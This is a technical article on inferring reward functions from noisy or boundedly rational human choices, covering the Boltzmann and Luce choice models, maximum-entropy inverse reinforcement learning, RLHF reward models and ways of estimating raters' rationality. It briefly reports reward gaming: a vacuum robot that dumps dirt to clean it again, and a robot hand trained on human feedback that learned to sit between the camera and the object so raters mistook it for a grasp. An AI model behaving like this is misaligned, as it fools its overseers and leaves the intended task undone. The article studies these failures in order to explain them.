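# Learning from noisy or boundedly rational human feedback: noise models and the difficulty of telling noise from systematic error

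## Learning a reward from what people choose and do

Reward inference means working out what a person values from their behaviour or feedback. An AI system starts with a record of choices, such as the routes a driver took or the answers a reader preferred, and infers a reward function, which assigns each outcome or course of action a number for how much the person values it. The system can then search for the behaviour with the highest number. Because people make mistakes, the system also needs a human model, an assumption about how someone with a given reward function behaves. The human model determines how much the system infers from any one choice. If the model is wrong, the system can learn the wrong reward function even when the records are accurate.

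### Why rewards come from people

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward, works well when somebody can write the reward down. In chess, the reward is one point for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a draw. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is unclear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Rough substitutes tend to reward the wrong behavior. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded each time it cleans up dirt earns the most by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

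Even when designers can list everything that matters, they may not know how to weigh it. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave the example of driving, where a driver trades off several things at once and few people could write down how much each one counts. They proposed to infer these weights by watching an expert drive. The usual reason for learning a reward instead of copying the expert's actions comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whom The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes as calling the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a preference for quiet roads still applies in the next town, where a habit of turning left at the church is useless.

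### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration is a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) that a person produces, such as a route or a robot arm's movement. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which left no room for mistakes.

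Real demonstrations are messier, as route choice shows. Drivers choose routes by weighing traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, but they seldom state how. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes an attempt to recover those weights worldwide. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey such methods in economics and machine learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They report that the Google study used 110 million trips and 360 million parameters, and they know of no larger published application. The learned reward picked out the driver's exact route in 49.6% of car trips, against 42.8% for a hand-designed score that combined expected travel time with penalties. In about half the trips, the driver still took a different route from the one the reward favoured. The Google team also removed trips that contained loops before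 fitting the model. They did so for data quality, but it amounts to a judgement that drivers who go round in a circle don't do so because they prefer it.

Even demonstrations without mistakes have limits. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that they require someone who can do the task well, that it is hard for the learner to outperform its teacher, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A pairwise comparison only requires a person to pick the better of two trajectories or two written answers. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips, and a typical pair took them three to five seconds to compare. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious reward to write down.

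*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from an option set, the alternatives the learner assumes the person had. For a comparison, the option set is the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have produced, so one demonstration can rule out far more candidate rewards than one comparison. But nobody observes that larger set, so the learner may be wrong about what it contains.

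Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping how chatbots answer, also usually learns from comparisons. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three processes. First, people evaluate a language model's outputs, often by choosing between two. Supervised learning then uses those evaluations to train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF beside two other stages of current training, instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF handles preferences too subtle to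 quantify, and Lambert describes its reward signal as at best a proxy for the real objective.

### The inference step

The reward function has parameters $\theta$. For a driver, these might be weights on minutes of travel and quality of the view. Measurable properties like these, on which the reward may depend, are called features. The reward functions that the learner considers possible make up its hypothesis space. The human model gives $P(c \mid \theta)$, the probability that a person with reward $\theta$ makes the choice $c$. The most common human model, the Boltzmann model, makes this probability proportional to the exponential of the chosen option's reward, but the inference works the same way with any other human model.

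Maximum likelihood selects the reward that makes the whole record of choices $c_1, \dots, c_n$ most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid \theta)$$

For demonstrations the product can run over every step of every trajectory. A Bayesian update keeps all the candidates in play. It starts from a prior $P(\theta)$, the learner's belief before seeing the choice, and reweights it:

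$$P(\theta \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(c \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The sum in the denominator is often too large to compute. Jeon and colleagues note that researchers therefore approximate the update or use maximum likelihood instead, which is common when the reward function is a neural network. Both formulas take $P(c \mid \theta)$ as given, with no step to check that it matches how the person actually chooses.

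Suppose a driver can reach work in 20 minutes by the motorway or 28 by the coast road, and she takes the coast road. She may have missed the turning by mistake, she may wrongly believe that roadworks still block the motorway, or she may like the view. The learner considers two possible rewards. In one, only time matters (prior probability 80%), and in the other, the view is worth the extra eight minutes (20%). Under the learner's model of the driver, she takes the route her reward favours 90% of the time and otherwise takes the other by mistake. One trip along the coast then raises the probability of the second reward from 20% to 69%, and three in a row raise it above 99%.

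Suppose we change only the human model, so that it allows a 30% chance, whatever her reward, that she holds the false belief about the roadworks and holds it every morning. After the same three trips, the probability of the view-loving reward is about 45%. A thousand more trips would not change it, because a driver in a hurry who believes in the roadworks behaves exactly like a driver who loves the sea. Maximum likelihood selects the view-loving reward under both human models, so it doesn't show that the probabilities are close to even under the second.

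Someone could gather more evidence by telling her that the motorway is clear and seeing what she does the next day. When the reward is not in doubt, researchers can instead use behaviour to learn about beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis servers, who can safely be assumed to want to win the game, so where they choose to serve gives information about what they believe. When neither the reward nor the beliefs are known, many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

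There are also more than three possible explanations. A driver new to the town might take the coast road once just to find out how long it takes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on imperfect humans assumed instead that a person's policy (their rule for choosing actions) stays fixed over time.

### Noise, systematic error and bounded rationality

Noise is random deviation from the choice with the highest reward. It averages out over repeated choices. A driver in a hurry who sometimes misses the turning still takes the motorway most mornings. Systematic error, or bias, is deviation in a consistent direction, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. The belief in the roadworks produces systematic error.

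In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, so equal amounts of bias and noise reduce accuracy equally. He was mainly concerned with variation between people, such as insurance underwriters who price the same case differently, whereas reward inference also has to deal with variation within one person. But his point that noise is a property of a collection of judgements, not of any single one, also applies to reward inference. So does his point that an organisation can measure its noise without knowing the right answer, by giving many people the same case and looking at the spread. Measuring bias, the average error, does require a correct answer to compare with, and in reward inference the correct answer is what the learner is trying to find.

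Whether a choice counts as noise depends on how much the observer knows. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who estimate preferences from behaviour often assume that people choose optimally given everything they know, and that their choices look random only because the analyst sees just part of that information. Under this assumption, the driver on the coast road may have made no error, because she may have had a reason the analyst couldn't see, such as a parcel to drop off.

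Bounded rationality is the idea that people decide as well as their limited information and computing power allow. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term as an alternative to the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes that agent as knowing all the options, foreseeing all the consequences and being able to solve the resulting optimisation problem however complex it is. Simon wanted to replace this with behaviour that fits the capacities "actually possessed by organisms, including man". Bounded rationality can cause both random and systematic errors. A driver who glances hurriedly at a map will overrate some routes and underrate others, while one who saves effort by never looking at a map will repeat the same mistake for years.

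Most methods account only for random noise. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, included in their human model a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people slip at some constant rate however obvious the better clip is. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) calls the general assumption that feedback is noisy but unbiased plainly wrong, and says it is popular because it keeps learning tractable. Casper and colleagues report a case in which the assumption failed. Raters watched two-dimensional images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and the robot learned to place its hand between the viewer and the object instead. The raters could not distinguish this from a real grasp, so their mistakes were all in the same direction, and additional raters watching the same images would have had the same trouble.

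### When the human model is wrong

Misspecification means that the learner's assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. The confidence of the learner that allowed only for slips rose with every trip, but that learner was misspecified if the driver believed there were roadworks, because neither of its two rewards, combined with slips, describes such a person.

Given enough data, maximum likelihood selects the reward whose predicted behaviour has the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's actual behaviour. The KL divergence measures how far a model's probabilities $Q$ are from the true probabilities $P$. It is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over all outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities, and is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere and positive otherwise. If the human model is correct, the learner finds the true reward or another that predicts the same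 choices. An incorrect human model leads it to whichever reward best compensates for the model's error, such as a love of the sea in the driver's case.

How much this matters depends on the fault. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers two cases under a common model of noisy experts. If the expert is twice as reliable as the learner assumes, the learner infers a reward with every value doubled (provided its hypothesis space includes values that large), and the ranking of routes stays the same. If the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal of the task, the learned reward contains the same mistake, and no number of demonstrations removes it. Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that if a human model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it is impossible to infer the correct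 reward from behaviour with that model. That seems about right for a consistent error, but it is too strong for a wrong noise level, since the learner would predict the person badly and still rank the options correctly.

So the damage depends on the kind of departure, but the record of choices doesn't show which kind each one is. When a person departs from what a candidate reward predicts, the learner has to work out whether the cause is chance, a consistent error by the person, or its own mistaken idea of what the person wants.

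## The Boltzmann model of noisy choice

The Boltzmann model attributes every such departure to chance, and it treats costly mistakes as rarer than cheap ones. Under this model, also called noisy rationality, a person with reward function $r$ who faces the option set $C$ picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The denominator sums the same exponential over all the options, so the probabilities sum to one. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks high-reward options. At $\beta = 0$, every option is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows without limit, only the best options have nonzero probability, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward function, which must assign the chosen option at least as much reward as every other option in the set.

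Psychologists, economists and computer scientists reached this formula from different starting points, and they did not all think of the randomness as error.

### From Luce's axiom to exponentiated reward

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from a condition on choice frequencies that does not mention rewards at all. Suppose a commuter can take the motorway, the coast road or a back road. Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability that she takes the coast road is the product of two others: the probability that she takes either the coast road or the motorway, and the probability that she would take the coast road if those two were the only roads open. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, write this for an option $a$ in a smaller set $M'$ inside a larger set $M$:

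$$P(a, M) = P(a, M') \sum_{a' \in M'} P(a', M)$$

Let $M'$ contain just $a$ and $b$, write the same equation for $b$, and divide one by the other. The sum cancels:

$$\frac{P(a, M)}{P(b, M)} = \frac{P(a, \{a,b\})}{P(b, \{a,b\})}$$

So the odds of the coast road against the motorway are the same whether or not the back road is open. Now choose any one option as a yardstick and let $v(a)$ be the odds of $a$ against it. Every ratio of probabilities equals a ratio of these $v$ values, and the probabilities sum to one, so

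$$P(a, M) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in M} v(b)}$$

A different yardstick multiplies every $v$ by the same constant and changes nothing else. (The derivation needs every probability to lie strictly between zero and one.)

An experimenter can check the rule's consequences. If the commuter favours the coast road over the motorway by 2 to 1, and the motorway over the back road by 3 to 1, she must favour the coast road over the back road by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. When the data contain only choices between pairs, the axiom itself places no restriction on them, because there is no smaller set to compare with. Luce's product rule takes its place. As Alós-Ferrer and Mihm explain it, people may choose in circles (coast over motorway, motorway over back road, back road over coast), but they must do so equally often in both directions.

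According to Decision Science News, Luce wanted a simple theory with many surprising consequences, so that when one of them failed it would be clear which assumption needed work. He did not offer the axiom as the correct theory of choice, and he intentionally left out the similarity of options, the effects of context and response times. Leaving out similarity matters a lot for routes, because in the model, adding a near-copy of one route takes probability away from all the others.

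Luce's $v$ values must be positive, but rewards can be negative, as when they count minutes lost. The usual next step, described in *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), is to make $v$ an exponential function of reward, which gives the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Setting $v(c) = \exp(\beta\, r(c))$ gives the formula at the start of this section, which roboticists call the Boltzmann model when the options are trajectories. Under this rule, only differences in reward affect the choice, because adding the same constant to every reward multiplies every $v$ by the same factor, which cancels.

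Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that any set of $v$ values can be rewritten with $u = \ln v$, so a dataset fits the exponential form exactly when it fits Luce's. The exponential form adds an assumption only when the learner treats $u$ as the person's reward and adds it up. Suppose someone's choices among three meals give $v$ values of 1, 2 and 4. If $v$ is the reward, the worst and best meals together (total 5) are better than two of the middle meal (total 4). If $\ln v$ is the reward, the two bundles are worth the same. Choice frequencies among single meals are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is right.

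### Two options

With two options, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $\exp(\beta\, r(a))$ gives

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[r(a) - r(b)]\right)}$$

where $a \succ b$ means that the person picks $a$ over $b$. This S-shaped logistic function of the reward gap is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, use it as the human model when they fit an RLHF reward model by maximum likelihood. If the reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, the procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

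The percentages below are how often the person picks the better option.

| $\beta$ | Reward gap 0.5 | Reward gap 1 | Reward gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

At a gap of 1, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 3 increases the person's chance of choosing the better option from about 62% to about 95%. For the driver who took her favoured route 90% of the time, the product of $\beta$ and the gap was about 2.2, the natural logarithm of her 9-to-1 odds.

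Some numbers appear in the table more than once. The person picks the better option 62% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ with a gap of 1, and also at $\beta = 1$ with a gap of 0.5. Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward enters the formula, and since $\tfrac{\beta}{2} \cdot 2r = \beta r$, doubling all the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves every choice probability unchanged, in every option set. Comparisons alone therefore fix the product and leave its two factors open. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* contains an explicit formula for the reward that reproduces a person's choice frequencies $p(a)$ over a set of options $A$:

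$$r(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a' \in A} \log p(a')\right) + \text{constant}$$

If someone picks one answer over another 73% of the time, the difference in reward between the two answers is 1 if $\beta$ is 1, 2 if $\beta$ is 0.5, and a third if $\beta$ is 3. Many versions of the model leave out $\beta$, including the one that Liu, Shi and Sun give for language models. The size of the learned rewards then depends partly on how reliable the raters are.

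This does no harm when the system only has to rank options, but it matters when the system weighs the reward against something else. In RLHF, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe it, the language model maximizes the learned reward minus a penalty, which is a constant $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the model before this stage. More consistent raters produce larger learned rewards, and doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\tau$. A careful group of raters could thus push the language model further from its starting point than a careless group with the same preferences. The same problem arises when comparing two people, because a large learned weight on safety may come from someone who cares a great deal about safety or from someone who rarely makes mistakes.

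### Corrections, commands and other choices

Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback they cover as a choice from a set of options, even pushing a robot's arm aside, and model that choice with the Boltzmann formula. Besides the option set, this requires a grounding function, which maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. The mapping is needed because the reward function rates trajectories and cannot rate a push directly.

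| Feedback | Option set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | Itself |
| Correction by hand | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, smoothly bent to follow the push |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | The trajectory so far followed by standing still, or the full planned trajectory |
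| Spoken instruction | Everything the person could have said | A random pick among the trajectories that fit the words |

Each kind of feedback gives the learner evidence only about how the options differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the answer may show that the robot should keep off the rug, but not whether the goal is worth reaching. A demonstration gives evidence about the goal because the option set includes paths that never get there, while a correction gives none because every altered version of the plan still ends at the goal. The conclusions depend on the option set as much as on what the person did, and the learner has to guess that set for demonstrations, corrections and instructions.

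### Maximum entropy over routes

For demonstrations, the exponential formula can also be derived without Luce's axiom. Abbeel and Ng looked for behaviour with the same average features as the expert's, such as the same miles of motorway and number of left turns per trip. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, matching them guarantees the same average reward, whatever the weights are. But many mixtures of routes have the same averages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the mixture with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. They argued that any other mixture would favour some routes for reasons that the features do not support.

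Let $f(\xi)$ be the feature totals of a trajectory $\xi$ and $\tilde f$ their average in the demonstrations. The task is to maximize the entropy $-\sum_\xi P(\xi) \log P(\xi)$ subject to $\sum_\xi P(\xi) f(\xi) = \tilde f$ and to the probabilities summing to one. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, with $\theta$ for the features, and set the derivative with respect to $P(\xi)$ to zero. The result is $\log P(\xi) = \theta^\top f(\xi) + \text{constant}$, or

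$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(\theta^\top f(\xi'))}$$

This is the Boltzmann model over whole trajectories. The multipliers $\theta$ act as the reward weights, and $\beta$ has disappeared into them.

To find the weights, the learner maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient is the demonstrators' average features minus the averages the model predicts. If the drivers cover four miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts three, the learner raises the weight on motorway miles, and it stops adjusting the weights when the averages match. Listing all the routes would take too long, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the sums over routes recursively, working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the same likelihood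 and gradient.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic, trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the remaining 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. To save computation, the researchers restricted the model to a limited class of reasonably good routes, which meant assuming that drivers never took a thoroughly bad one.

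A closer competitor in the same test applied the Boltzmann formula at each junction instead of to whole routes, making the probability of a turn proportional to $\exp(Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ is the best total reward still available after taking the turn. The two versions can give different probabilities even when the rewards are the same. Suppose three equally good routes lead across town, and two of them share the first turn. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third. The junction-by-junction model gives each first turn a probability of one half, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. As a result, the most rewarding route may not be the most probable one, which Ziebart and colleagues considered a serious fault in a model for inferring rewards. In practice the difference was modest, with the junction-by-junction model matching 77.3% of the distance.

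The 2008 formula is only approximate when actions have random outcomes, because it relies on that randomness having little effect on behaviour. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe the formula's successor, maximum causal entropy, as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Where the randomness might come from

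Neither Luce's axiom nor the argument about routes explains why a person would choose at random. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested a mechanism in which each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the person picks the option with the highest total at that moment. Economists call these random utility models. Thurstone gave the disturbances a normal distribution. If they instead follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a disturbance of at most $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$, the result is exactly the Boltzmann model.

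Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof of this result, which he credits to Holman and Marley. It amounts to turning the choice into a race between alarm clocks. A Gumbel disturbance is minus the logarithm of $Y$, where $Y$ is the waiting time for an event that happens at random at a rate of one per unit of time. The person picks the option with the largest $u_i - \log Y_i$, which is also the option with the smallest $Y_i / e^{u_i}$. That quantity is the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at rate $e^{u_i}$. The probability that a given alarm rings first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

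$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Setting $u_i = \beta\, r_i$ gives the Boltzmann model. This is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise of scale $1/\beta$ to the rewards themselves, so a low $\beta$ means more noise.

Some other distributions also produce the logistic curve for choices between two options. Yellott proved that only the Gumbel agrees with Luce's axiom once the data include choices among three options. He also showed that, among models with independent disturbances, only the Gumbel guarantees a milder condition. Under this condition, someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk should be just as likely to take coffee when offered five identical cups of each.

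The economist Daniel McFadden used the same mathematics, but attributed the randomness to differences in taste across a population. In Access Magazine, he describes building the model, which economists call multinomial logit, from the work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. He started from the idea that tastes vary, so the costs and other attributes of the options determine the point at which people switch from one to another. If 73% of commuters take the train, the other 27% may prefer to drive. A learner that pools choices from many people and fits a single $\beta$ cannot distinguish this population from one in which everyone prefers the train and 27% of choices are mistakes.

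Jeon and colleagues offer a justification that does treat the randomness as imperfection. It starts from Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose the person accepts an average reward that is $\varepsilon$ below the best available. Many patterns of choice have that average, and Jeon and colleagues again take the one with the greatest entropy, to avoid assuming anything else about the person. The result is the Boltzmann model, with a $\beta$ that falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. For two options whose rewards differ by 1, an average shortfall of 0.05 corresponds to $\beta = 3$ and a shortfall of 0.27 to $\beta = 1$. At a shortfall of 0.5, $\beta$ is zero and the person picks each option equally often. Any larger shortfall makes $\beta$ negative, which means the person picks the worse option more often than the better one.

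This argument doesn't justify using one $\beta$ for all of a person's choices. It yields a separate $\beta$ for each option set, even if the person's tolerance is fixed. Someone who accepts an average loss of 0.27 has a $\beta$ of 1 when two options differ in value by 1, and about 0.66 when they differ by 4. Maximum entropy is also a rule about what an observer should assume when they know only the average shortfall, so it isn't evidence that people's errors are random. For example, a commuter who found an acceptable route years ago and has never looked for a better one is satisficing, but her choices aren't random.

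### An odd kind of bounded rationality

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* raises the more basic objection that Boltzmann choice does not capture bounded rationality, because a person who followed the formula exactly would need to know the rewards exactly. She would have to pick the better of two routes 73% of the time when the gap in reward is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2, so her choices would have to depend on the true gap. For a whole trajectory, the formula depends on the reward of every alternative. A person with limited time would have trouble working all this out, and if she could, it would be strange for her not to take the best route. The objection seems right if the formula is meant to describe a calculation that people carry out.

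Similar choices can arise without such a calculation. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) model a decision maker who balances the value of the likely outcomes against a penalty for making the choice less random. The penalty is measured by entropy, and it makes some imprecision the best policy. They also derive this behaviour from normalization, a computation that neuroscientists have found in the brain's representation of value. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm mention two other models that yield the formula. In the standard drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. In the rational inattention model, gathering information takes effort, and a person decides how much to gather before choosing.

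These accounts answer part of the objection by explaining why someone with limited precision, who doesn't first know the rewards exactly, would make errors that lose a lot of reward less often than errors that lose only a little. They explain less well the choices of the commuter who has never heard of the back road, or who can't plan more than two turns ahead, because a single number for precision does not represent which options she considers or how far ahead she looks.

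### What the model assumes about errors

Errors in the Boltzmann model become rarer as the reward gap grows. That much is also true of Thurstone's normal disturbances, which give

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each disturbance. As with $\beta$, choices cannot determine $\sigma$ separately from the size of the rewards. A constant error rate is the simplest alternative: the person picks the worse option a fixed share of the time, however obvious the better one is. The next table gives the probability of an error under each model, with $\sigma$ set so that the normal curve stays close to the logistic one.

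| Human model | $\beta$ × gap = 1 | $\beta$ × gap = 3 | $\beta$ × gap = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 27% | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| Thurstone (normal) | 28% | 3.9% | 0.02% |
| Constant error rate of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The Boltzmann model and Thurstone's normal-curve model make nearly the same predictions for close calls. Yellott recounts that Luce published a table showing how little they differ for pairs, and that a large body of paired-comparison data fitted both models well, along with a third model based on thresholds. Their predictions differ only on easy choices, where errors are so rare that measuring their frequency takes a great many observations. Researchers therefore prefer the Boltzmann model more for its convenient mathematics than for evidence about how human errors are distributed. Thurstone was also tentative about the normal curve and suggested that others try triangular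 distributions.

Under the Boltzmann model, the frequency of errors depends on the gap in reward between the options, so a learner that sees someone choose A over B 73% of the time can infer how much better A is, up to the unknown $\beta$. Under a constant error rate, the same record shows only which option is better. The two models also differ in how heavily they penalize a careless slip on an easy question. In maximum likelihood estimation, the penalty for each observation is the negative logarithm of its probability. At $\beta$ × gap = 6, the penalty for one slip is about 6.0 under the Boltzmann model and 2.3 under a constant error rate of 10%. The Boltzmann learner can reduce that penalty by lowering its estimate of the gap, so a few stray clicks can make a large difference in reward look small. The 10% allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues added to the logistic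 formula guards against this.

The model also treats errors as independent from one choice to the next, so the likelihood is a product over choices. Three identical trips therefore count as three pieces of evidence, even if one mistaken belief produced all of them. Within a single choice, the model assumes that the disturbances to different options are independent as well. Yellott shows that this second assumption can fail without affecting choices if the same random amount is added to every option, because that amount cancels. This would happen if a bad mood made all the routes look equally worse. But he notes that if any form of dependence between the disturbances is allowed, their distribution cannot be identified from choices.

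Finally, the Boltzmann model assumes that errors don't favour any particular option, because every option's disturbance has the same distribution. Suppose instead that the commuter overrates the coast road by the same amount $b$ every morning. The probability that she takes it is then proportional to $\exp(\beta\,[r(\text{coast}) + b])$. An unbiased person for whom the coast road is worth $b$ more would choose it just as often. The Boltzmann model therefore fits the commuter's choices perfectly, and the learner wrongly adds $b$ to its estimate of her reward for the coast road.

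## Estimating how noisy a person is

Before a learner can use the Boltzmann model, someone has to choose or estimate $\beta$. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, report that earlier work usually either left $\beta$ out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used the same value for every kind of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes adjusting $\beta$, describes a single fixed value as still the standard approach in language-model training.

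### What the assumed value does

Suppose a learner is deciding between two candidate rewards. Under one, answer A is better than answer B by 1, and under the other, B is better by 1. Each time the person picks A, the Bayesian update multiplies the odds in favour of the A-preferring reward by

$$\frac{P(A \succ B \mid \text{A better})}{P(A \succ B \mid \text{B better})} = e^{\beta}$$

This factor is 1.6 if the learner assumes a $\beta$ of 0.5, and 20 if it assumes a $\beta$ of 3, so the assumed $\beta$ determines how much weight the learner gives each observation, including the person's mistakes.

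Suppose A is in fact better and the person's true $\beta$ is 0.5, so she picks A 62% of the time. She will pick B at least four times in about 7% of runs of five questions. The table shows the probabilities that a learner starting from even odds assigns after four Bs and one A. It also shows how far correct answers must outnumber mistakes before the learner assigns 99% probability to the right reward.

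| Assumed $\beta$ | Probability of the wrong reward after four mistakes in five | Lead needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 10 |
| 1 | 95% | 5 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 2 |

A learner that overestimates $\beta$ becomes nearly certain of the wrong reward after the person makes a few mistakes in a row, while one that underestimates it has to ask more questions.

In the earlier example of the reliable expert, a wrong $\beta$ didn't change the ranking of routes, but that result depends on having plenty of data and a hypothesis space that includes rewards of every size. Here both candidates have a gap of exactly 1, so a smaller gap can't account for the mistakes, and they count as evidence that B is better.

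Ghosal and colleagues prove a general result about the danger of overestimating $\beta$. If a person's choice falls short of the best option by $\Delta$ under the true reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most $e^{-\hat\beta\Delta}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the value the learner assumes. For $\Delta = 2$, that bound is 14% at $\hat\beta = 1$ and about two in a billion at $\hat\beta = 10$. They also argue that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever value the learner assumes. This claim is too strong, because the proof drops the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the true gap in reward between two answers is 1 and the person always picks the better one. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ will rate a gap of 2 as more likely, because that gap gives each choice a probability of 88% instead of 73%. The learner still ranks the answers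 correctly in this example, which fits their simulations, where underestimating $\beta$ made the learned reward values less accurate but did little harm to the resulting behaviour. They advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of $\beta$ is available.

### Three ways to fit β

The most direct way to measure $\beta$ is calibration, which means giving the person a task whose reward the learner already knows. An experimenter might tell her that red squares earn three points and blue squares lose one, and then ask her to choose a route. If two options differ by a known gap $\Delta$ and she picks the better one a share $p$ of the time, then

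$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With larger option sets, the learner searches for the $\beta$ that makes her choices most probable under the known reward.

Calibration separates $\beta$ from the scale of the reward because the learner knows the reward and can't rescale it, which leaves only $\beta$ to explain the person's error rate. Kaufmann and colleagues state that $\beta$ is not identifiable without a known reward. But the estimated $\beta$ is expressed per point of the calibration reward, so it applies to another task only if her mistakes depend on the real reward in the same way. The simulations by Ghosal and colleagues guarantee this by giving every reward function the same overall size. It is much harder to check for someone's own preferences, which don't come in points. The person also has to adopt the assigned reward as if it were her own, which Ghosal and colleagues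 list as a limitation.

Another approach is to infer $\beta$ and the reward together. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) does this by placing a prior on $\beta$. The choices still depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so only the prior or a normalisation (a rule that fixes the size of the reward) can separate the two. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) accordingly treats the noise level as meaningful only relative to the chosen normalisation.

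Economists can set the scale of the reward in two equivalent ways. According to *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026), they usually fix the scale of the noise and estimate every weight in the reward, but they can also fix the weight of one attribute and estimate the scale of the noise. For the driver, a learner could set the penalty for a minute's delay to 1 and then estimate $\beta$. A driver who hardly cares about time would then get a low $\beta$ and very large weights on everything else, even if she rarely made mistakes.

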